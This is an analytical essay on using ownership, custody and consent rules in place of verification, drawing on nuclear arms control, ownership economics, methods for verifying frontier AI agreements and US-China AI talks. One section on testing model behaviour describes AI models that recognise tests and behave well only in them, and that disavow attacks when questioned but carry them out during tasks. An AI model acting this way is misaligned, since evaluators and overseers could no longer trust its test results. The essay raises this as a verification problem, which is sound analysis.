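# Ownership and control as substitutes for verification, from nuclear energy to frontier AI

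## When checking fails, and what ownership can do instead

Structural control is an arrangement of ownership, custody or consent that limits what a party can do with a dangerous asset, or gain from it, whether or not anyone is watching. Most of the experience comes from nuclear energy, where governments have set up joint enrichment companies, built fuel banks and left uranium or warheads in another party's keeping. Proposals for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) borrow from all of these, and include a jointly owned AI developer and chips that run only when several parties agree. Structural control is attractive in both fields because agreements to limit a technology normally depend on checking, and some things are very hard to check. American planners made this argument in 1946, when they proposed an international owner for atomic energy.

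Verification means determining whether a party is following an agreed rule. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) starts with the example of a parent checking that a child has brushed its teeth, which needs no equipment because the evidence is usually plain. Between rival states, the evidence is incomplete and often deliberately obscured, so they need monitoring, the continuing collection of evidence through inspections, sensors and records.

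A state can have good monitoring and still lack verification. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty agreed later that year did not ban underground tests.

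Structural control limits what people can do, even when nobody checks on them. If a safe needs two keys held by two people, neither can open it alone, even if nobody ever inspects it, but this doesn't rule out a second safe.

### Two ways that verification fails

Sometimes permitted and forbidden activities look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily a technology's military use can be told apart from its civilian use. This depends on physical characteristics, how much of their development the two uses share, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other.

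Checking long-range rockets went from hard to easy within a decade. In 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites but could not separate them from the missile force, which used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both military and civilian sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the late 1960s military missiles were going into hardened underground silos, which had no civilian equivalent, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites above ground. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections.

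Daley contrasts the silo with a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, though Daley adds that ordinary disputes over confidentiality, biodefence and export controls are also part of the reason.

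The secrets around the fermenter relate to what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector learns by accident. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies into 29 historical episodes, since some of the technologies changed character over time.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
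|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements with varied verification | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in three, with intrusive inspection for nuclear and chemical |
| Many uses | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Mostly agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited inspection | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970, biotechnology after 1953. One agreement, with no means of verification |

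Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone, and they expect AI to fall into it. The evidence for the dead zone is thinner than the number of cases suggests. They score motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, yet they record no attempt to limit these vehicles. The best-documented case is anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers negotiated over three times without success between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures needed for inspection could create unacceptable risks.

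Nuclear technology lies outside the dead zone. A civilian enrichment plant looks much like a military one, but it stands apart from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much else. AI is likely to be harder to inspect, so where a nuclear arrangement relied on inspectors, its AI counterpart may have to do without them.

Even where inspections could show whether a state is complying, the access they require may make that state less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off, and Iraq is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned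 to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections that did take place never provided enough reassurance, which contributed to the 2003 war.

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, if openness doesn't reduce the inspected side's security, some level of monitoring, not necessarily perfect, always makes a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If openness does reduce that security, it must lie between a minimum, below which cheating escapes detection too often, and a maximum, above which the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection makes a deal possible. Structural control is of interest mainly because it might lower the minimum openness required.

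### The compliance condition

Let G be what a party gains by cheating, p the chance that the other side detects it, and L the loss that follows detection. Cheating pays when

G > pL

This is a stripped-down version of one of Coe and Vaynman's results. In their model a state may secretly invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible only if

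δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ discounts the future, S is the surplus the deal creates over what both sides would have after its collapse, W is the cheater's position once armed, and V is its position under punishment. The left side corresponds to pL and the right side to G. The square bracket is the chance that the cheating is exposed, either by detection or by the finished weapon itself, and S is the most the cheater can lose.

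The longer formula shows that L has a limit, which the short one leaves out. The injured side punishes by withdrawing the rewards of the deal, and it would never have offered rewards greater than the deal was worth to it. A larger L has to come from somewhere else, such as property that the cheater has already handed over.

In an invented case, G = 10 and L = 40, in arbitrary units, and p = 0.1. The expected loss from cheating is 4 and the gain is 10, so cheating is worthwhile. Detection alone would deter it only if p rose above G/L, which is 0.25. A structure can change the result in four ways.

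| Effect | Change in the example | Gain against expected loss | Detection chance above which cheating stops paying | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise p | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 against 12 | 0.25 | Partners' staff inside a joint enrichment plant or AI developer |
| Cut G | 10 to 3 | 3 against 4 | 0.075 | Fuel banks; access to AI in return for restraint |
| Raise L | 40 to 120 | 10 against 12 | 0.083 | Valuable material in a partner's custody; a shared supply that a cheater would lose |
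| Remove the option | Use requires another party's consent | No gain available from this asset | None for this asset | International ownership; warheads, chips or model weights under shared control; new owners, trusts and charters at companies |

Many real arrangements belong in more than one row. A joint plant puts foreign staff next to the machines and also gives each partner fuel that it would lose by cheating. Effects that are too weak to deter cheating alone can also deter it together. Cutting G to 7 is not enough (7 against 4), and neither is raising p to 0.2 (10 against 8), but doing both is enough (7 against 8).

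The fourth column shows how much checking each structure still requires. Cutting G to 3 lowers the necessary detection rate from one violation in four to about one in thirteen. That makes a technology in the dead zone much easier to monitor, but some detection is still necessary, because a bigger L does nothing if p is zero. It is also common for violations to be detected but not acted on, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control. It argues that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations in order to protect the arms-control process. If p is 0.9 but the violator loses only 10 from the response, the expected loss is 9 and the violator still gains by cheating.

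### Owners and hostages

In economic theory, owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it. An agreement on frontier AI would have many such gaps, since nobody can list the uses of a model that does not exist yet.

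*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces ownership to the power to exclude others from an asset. In one example, a chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef expects a three-way split of the 240, which would give him 80, less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns it, the split is two ways and the chef gets 120, so he does. No contract obliges him to learn; his choice depends on who can exclude him from the yacht, because he expects to bargain with them. When using a chip or a warhead requires the consent of several parties, each holds a share of this power to exclude.

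Hart and Moore distinguish control of an asset from a claim on its profits, although the two often go together. A partner who has a share of the revenue but no control over the machines may have less reason to cheat, yet cannot stop others from cheating.

Ownership also has drawbacks. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot promise to intervene only in certain cases, because residual rights are the ones that nobody could specify beforehand. A manager who has lost control may then put too little effort into the business. A government thinking of handing its best AI laboratory to a shared owner would have reason to worry about both problems.

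A party can raise L by giving a hostage, which here means something of value that it puts at risk as security for its own good conduct. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) deals with reciprocal acts of this kind that safeguard a relationship, mainly where the parties have made irreversible and specialised investments. Grossman and Hart, following Williamson, note that a hostage lets a seller penalise a buyer who refuses delivery when the contract has no penalty for cancellation. In the invented case above, a party that deposits an asset worth 80 with its partner raises L from 40 to 120.

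But the partner now has a reason to allege a breach and keep the 80. This is less of a problem if the asset is very valuable to the giver and nearly useless to the holder. Escrow, in which a third party holds the asset and releases it only on agreed conditions, also helps, although someone still has to establish whether those conditions are met.

In the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, Slantchev (2014) lists ways to make a promise or threat believable, including reducing one's freedom of action and changing future payoffs. A consent rule reduces freedom of action, while hostages and fuel banks change payoffs.

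### An owner who cannot see

In the economic theory of ownership, ownership helps with rules that nobody could write down in advance but does little about conduct that nobody can see. This limit matters more between rival states than between firms. Grossman and Hart assume that both managers see the same facts, and Hart and Moore make a similar assumption. In Grossman and Hart's model, no outsider, such as a court, could confirm those facts, so a contract cannot rely on them. They state that common ownership makes nothing newly observable, and that any audit an owner can order of a subsidiary is equally feasible when the subsidiary is a separate company. A footnote allows that the right to audit may itself be a residual right, in which case ownership does bring information with it.

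Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models an owner and a subordinate who know different things. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The more effort the owner makes, the more likely she is to discover the merits of the possible projects. When she discovers nothing, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. Overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the subordinate. Directors who must approve an AI training run that they cannot interpret are in much the same position as the uninformed owner.

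The owner in this model goes along with the subordinate partly because their aims overlap. Rival governments may share so few aims that an uninformed partner refuses everything and the joint project stalls.

Aghion and Tirole also note that a subordinate has more freedom when ownership is split among several superiors who must agree unanimously before they intervene. In a joint venture, the rule for handling disagreements therefore matters a great deal. One suspicious partner can halt a plant that needs every partner's consent to run, but if shutting it down requires unanimity, a single complicit partner can keep it going.

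### Five risks for shared facilities

The compliance condition says whether cheating pays, but cheating comes in several forms, and an arrangement can be strong against one and useless against another. The most convenient list comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. In June 2004 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed an international group of experts to study multilateral arrangements for the nuclear fuel cycle. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), sets out five risks, each of which has a fairly close counterpart in AI:

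- Diversion is the removal of material from a shared facility for a forbidden use. With AI it would be an undeclared training run on shared chips.
- Theft of fissile material corresponds to the copying of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, whereas a copied file leaves the original in place.
- Know-how can spread when sensitive technology passes from the shared facility to people with no right to it. Training methods could travel in the same way.
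- A parallel programme is a secret national effort that runs alongside the shared one.
- Breakout is open seizure. The host country expels the multinational staff, withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ends its safeguards agreement, and runs the plant for itself. A host could take over a data centre in the same manner.

The experts compared each multilateral option with a national facility under existing safeguards. The same comparison is fair for AI. To be worth having, a shared owner has to do better than a single national or corporate owner under whatever monitoring is available, but it does not have to be safe in every respect.

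Reducing one of the five risks can increase another. The experts observed that a multinational team on site reduces the risk of diversion, but its members could also carry know-how home. Breakout happens in full view, so p is already 1, and more monitoring might give earlier warning but would not deter it. The host just compares G with L. In the invented case the gain from seizure is smaller than the loss (10 against 40), but a shared plant may be bigger than anything the host would have built alone, and if seizing it is worth 50, the gain exceeds the loss. The plant's location and the losses the partners can impose after a seizure then matter more than the inspectors do.

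Joint ownership can make a secret parallel programme less attractive to the host by lawfully supplying what that programme would produce. But the partners cannot veto activity at a plant they do not know about, and to find it they need monitoring well beyond the shared site. The host's engineers may also use what they learned at the joint facility to build the hidden plant faster.

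## What can and cannot be verified in frontier AI development

A secret parallel programme in AI would need chips, electricity and engineers, all of which leave evidence. Governments could use that evidence to test claims about how many AI chips a party has, what a known cluster is running, whether a large undeclared training run is under way, and how a trained model will behave. These claims become harder to verify in roughly that order. Ownership or custody matters most for the claims that inspectors could not settle.

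Nearly all the technical work on these claims is recent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has authors from about twenty institutions and programmes, including a centre for nuclear non-proliferation. Much of the research focuses on training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, because a large training run needs a lot of equipment for a long time.

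### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits to data centres in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, so that no one can remove declared chips unnoticed. This needs no new technology, but the host has to let the inspectors in.

The alternative is to verify chips' locations remotely. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages, and answers queries from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a signed reply that arrives within one millisecond of the query proves that the key is within 150 kilometres of the server. If somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device, the reply does not show where the chip is. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem.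 The method also requires new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one.

They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a count can begin at the factory. But a seller's records may now cover only part of a country's stock. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A full count would therefore have to include chips made in Chinese factories. It would also have to include chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, which a count on Chinese soil would miss. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on those data centres in the same week as Bessent's remarks.

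If a country has a million chips and the count is accurate to 2%, as many as 20,000 could be missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the missing chips could be enough for a serious violation.

### What a known cluster is running

An inspector who knows that a building holds 10,000 chips still doesn't know whether the operator is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. One way to find out is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything the chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove what it did with 6.9 million of them, a forbidden training run that needs 2 million cannot fit into the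 remaining 0.3 million.

The 6.9 million is the hard part to prove, since an operator could register a training run as customer service. A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but this requires the model, its code and its data, which the operator wants to keep secret. The rerun would therefore have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". An operator might also design code and data to pass a partial rerun while hiding something else, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

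Baker and colleagues want several kinds of evidence at once. They describe six layers:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think any one of these layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They also expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until research advances substantially. For now, that leaves the three layers that depend on people.

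If each of those three has a 10% chance of exposing a violation and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. In the earlier invented example of the compliance condition, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 25%, so 27% would be just enough to deter it. But whistleblowing and interviews can both fail because the staff are loyal or frightened. If they always fail together, they count as one layer, the combined chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

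Another proposal avoids the need to identify what work the chips are doing. Chips that train a model together need fast connections because they constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's numbers, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything outside. Such a group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This structural control would be fairly cheap, since they think it would take only minor modifications to existing technology. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had added a faster cable, but they would not need to see any code.

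### Ruling out an undeclared run

A party that has accounted for its known clusters could still be training a model somewhere else. To rule this out, a verifier must show that there are no hidden data centres and no scattered collections of chips large enough to matter. The evidence is mostly indirect and consists of the chip count, the accounts of the known clusters, and whatever intelligence agencies and whistleblowers supply. Any error in the chip count therefore carries over into the verifier's conclusion.

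The chips used for a training run do not have to be in one place. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. A site with 5,000 of them would complete about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Six such sites working together would complete about 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a training run. Each site alone would be well below that level. This example ignores the time lost to coordinating distant sites.

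Without an agreement limiting AI development, companies would probably do their large runs in a few large data centres, where they are easiest to see. Scher and Thiergart expect that under an agreement, a violator would spread the work out to hide it, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Inspections would then cover more sites and more innocent businesses with secrets to protect.

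Daley also points out that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He therefore asks for evidence during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance. A uranium plant can still be shut down if it is discovered late, but closing a data centre would do little about a model whose weights are already on other machines.

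The most ambitious proposals depend on this kind of checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while keeping current, safe applications available. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, mainly by tracking chips, and would restrict dangerous research. The research limits would be harder to verify by tracking chips, because a new training method can often be tested on a small number of them.

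### Why a compute threshold loses its meaning

A threshold limits calculation because calculation is easier to measure than ability. The relation between the two changes as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every h months, a model that once took C₀ operations will take, after t months,

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates h at about eight months, with a range of roughly five to fourteen. The estimate is based on results from models released between 2012 and 2023. The table applies these rates to a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations.

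| Time since the parties set the threshold | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

At the central rate, a run that needs 30,000 chips for 100 days today would need 3,750 after two years. One of the six sites above contains more than that, so a violator would no longer have to split the work between sites. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and its data end in 2023, so the current rate could be quite different. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the requirement would fall by two thirds in two years.

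The parties could lower the compute threshold every year as training methods improve, but a lower threshold covers more training runs and companies, so it requires more inspection. They would also have to agree on how fast the methods are improving, even though the best ones are trade secrets. A laboratory that has privately found a way to train with a quarter of the compute can use a legal run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model that would otherwise take 10²⁶, and nobody outside would know that the threshold had stopped working.

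Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run, by training it further on particular skills or letting it do more computation before it answers. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from this extra computation without another training run. The computation happens while the model is in use, on chips that are lawfully serving customers. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover this stage too. One approach they find promising is to keep the model weights inside a secure data centre and monitor the centre closely.

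A party could obey a compute limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification. Proving that a model took fewer than X operations to train does not show that X was the right limit. Daley still considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term, because a large training run is visible and produces evidence before the model is complete.

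### How a trained model will behave

To verify a claim about behaviour, an inspector first has to know that the model being tested is the one the developer will use. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs only approved code and keeps its contents secret from both sides. It could use cryptography to confirm that the weights being tested are identical to those in service. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

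Even when an inspector has the right model, tests only sample its behaviour. If the model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean up to about 30,000 failures a day. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an inspector cannot easily arrange realistic tests of how a model would act during a war or a cyberattack.

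Tests become less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Inspectors would then observe 1 failure in 10,000 tests. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the real rate.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. A developer's new model might attack outside systems less often in tests than the old one did, but also remark more often that it is being tested.

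The new model may attack less often because it is safer or because it detects signs of a test, and the lower attack rate alone is not enough to tell which. Inspectors could not settle the matter by asking the model what it would do, because a model might describe an attack as harmful when questioned and still carry one out during a task.

AI also differs from arms control in that a developer may not know how its own model will behave in a new situation. A government that hides missiles knows it has them, so inspectors can try to learn the truth from its records and staff. If nobody at an AI company has discovered a behaviour, a whistleblower cannot reveal it, and a joint owner with full access to the laboratory would not know about it either. Joint owners could still refuse to release the model without having to predict its behaviour.

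Scher and Thiergart discuss building models that refuse to help anyone violate the agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Inspectors would also have to verify that the models refuse, which is itself a claim about behaviour.

### Physical access in place of missing tools

Most of these tools do not exist in a usable form. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes mechanisms of varying maturity and groups them into three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It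 recommends that the two countries develop mechanisms that both can trust.

Several authors are nonetheless optimistic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors with cameras can replace chips that report their location. Temporary access to an operator's code would help inspectors recognise training from power measurements, because they could see what known jobs look like in those measurements. Scher and Thiergart conclude that many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon. Baker and colleagues are hopeful because they could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, and because the layers of verification that depend on people need relatively little preparation.

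Scher and Thiergart say they assume substantial political will. Daley questions whether it would survive the inspections. He imagines a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a threshold. To check compliance, a monitor collects reports on chip use. Even in summary form, a series of these reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The other side can store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

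The inspected state therefore has to consider the most that anyone might ever learn from the data it hands over, so it restricts that data. This leaves the other side less certain, and opponents of the treaty there use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected state even more cautious. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

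Better analysis lowers the minimum openness that verification requires, because inspectors can detect cheating from less information. It also lowers the maximum openness that is safe, because the same information reveals more secrets. Under this transparency–security trade-off, the room for a deal shrinks if the maximum falls faster than the minimum. Daley gives good reasons to fear this but no measurements, and whether it happens probably depends on the claim being verified. Counting chips or checking cables reveals comparatively little about how a laboratory works, whereas records of what the chips are running can reveal its most valuable methods. Giving inspectors more access is therefore a good substitute for better verification technology in the first two tasks, but a riskier one in the third.

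Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it collects, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. He also wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on such tests to prepare the monitoring of the nuclear test ban, which he regards as far too slow for AI.

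### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety, but they have not announced any inspections or limits on training. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the dialogue to the Beijing summit in May 2026. China presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States.

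Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next session was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the leaders met, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

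President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control, and Trump opposed global rules that could stifle it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither that report nor AsiaOne's mentions a separate session of the officials' dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

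Bessent did announce one commitment after Shenzhen. He said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Outsiders would find this very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and the difference may be a single software setting.

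## The 1946 plan for an international owner of atomic energy

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, what the United States should propose at the United Nations for the control of atomic energy. The committee recruited a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The board's leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In March the board delivered its conclusions in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

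The consultants first tried to make inspection work, but decided unanimously that it could not be the main safeguard. They proposed instead that an international body own the dangerous parts of the industry. No government put the plan into practice, so the evidence for and against it is its reasoning, the negotiations it led to, and what became of its technical assumptions.

### The case against relying on inspectors

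Under the system that the consultants rejected, every country would have kept its own mines and reactors, promised not to make bombs, and let inspectors in. But uranium goes through mostly the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors could confirm that a reactor was producing plutonium, but not what the government would later do with it. They would also have had to watch every stage from mine to weapon, because the consultants found no single stage at which outside checks were reliable enough on their own.

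Inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of, and a government that meant to cheat with a new process would keep it secret. The consultants' report gives the example of enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity, but enrichment did not have to be done that way. Gas centrifuges later did it with a small fraction of the power, and inspectors trained to look for another Oak Ridge could have missed them.

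People with that much knowledge were unlikely to want the job. They would spend their days policing, auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, and the consultants called their motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". By one estimate, it would take 300 inspectors to have any real hope of preventing diversion at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find such inspections as obnoxious as anybody else would.

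The argument they stressed most was political. A country that lawfully builds up its atomic industry comes closer to a bomb, even if it has no plan to make one. Its rivals become afraid, which gives them a reason to start secret programmes. In the compliance condition, the gain from cheating, G, therefore rises as each side becomes less sure of the others. An inspectorate that could deter cheating at the start might be unable to a few years later, even if it was just as good at detection.

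The recruitment argument looks like the weakest of these today, because the IAEA has since built a professional inspectorate for state-owned plants. The overlap between peaceful and military work has caused more trouble than recruitment. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, names India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons.

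### Making existence the violation

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and run all the reactors and separation plants whose output could be used in bombs. It would also do research on atomic explosives, which countries would not be allowed to do themselves. Countries and companies could do most other atomic work, some of it under licence.

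Under this plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any national mine would break the agreement. Inspectors would not have to find out where the ore was going, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The consultants called a national mine a "red light" and thought that other governments need not wait for evidence about how its ore was used. They applied the same rule to reactors and to any interference with the Authority's own plants.

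Suppose, to take an invented example, that countries lawfully run 1,000 plants and that one of these is secretly diverting material. Inspectors examine them all. They detect real diversion 90% of the time, and they wrongly suspect an honest plant 2% of the time, perhaps because of a bookkeeping error. The share of alarms that are real is

(1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 999 × 0.02) = 0.9 / 20.88 ≈ 4%

The inspectors would probably catch the one cheat, but they would also raise about 20 false alarms. The cheat's government could truthfully reply that almost everyone the inspectors suspect turns out to be innocent. A second round of equally good checks on the suspects would raise the share who are actually cheating to about 67%, but only if the errors in the two rounds were unrelated. A plant with bad records would probably look suspicious both times.

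Now suppose that the Authority runs all the lawful plants and one country has built a plant of its own. Inspectors visit 1,000 other industrial sites, including the right one. All they ask is whether the site contains a reactor or an enrichment plant, so they make far fewer mistakes, say one in 10,000. They are no better at detection than before. The share becomes

(1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 999 × 0.0001) = 0.9 / 0.9999 ≈ 90%

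Nine out of ten alarms are now real. Inspectors can usually settle the remaining doubts with a second visit, because they can see whether a reactor is there, but they can't determine what a government intends however often they visit.

Grossman and Hart held that common ownership does not make anything observable that wasn't already. The 1946 plan did not depend on observing more, because it left no lawful explanation for a mine run by anyone other than the international owner. Seeing such a mine would therefore be evidence of a violation.

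The Authority's own plants would still be a risk, because some employees might divert material for their home countries. The consultants replied that an owner can choose what to build and how, unlike an inspector who arrives after someone else has built the plant. The Authority could leave a deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to audit, pick the enrichment method that was easiest to control, and lay out a plant so that theft would be noticed.

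Exclusive ownership would also have required little sacrifice in 1946, when few countries had any atomic industry to give up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the negotiations for lessons about new technologies and points out that AI is different in this respect. AI is already in wide commercial use, and private companies do most of the development. The existence of a data centre is therefore not in itself a warning sign of a violation, so AI proposals modelled on the 1946 plan have to reserve some narrower activity for the international owner.

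### The search that remained

In the second half of the example, the inspectors had a list of 1,000 sites that included the one with the plant. If the country let them into only half of the places where it might have put the plant, their chance of finding it would fall from 90% to 45%. Ownership makes evidence easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the need to find that evidence.

The consultants therefore wanted the Authority to survey the world continually for uranium and thorium, with a permanent right to return to any region as knowledge improved. They hoped the need for access would shrink as geologists ruled out more areas. They planned systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials, since a hidden plant is useless without ore.

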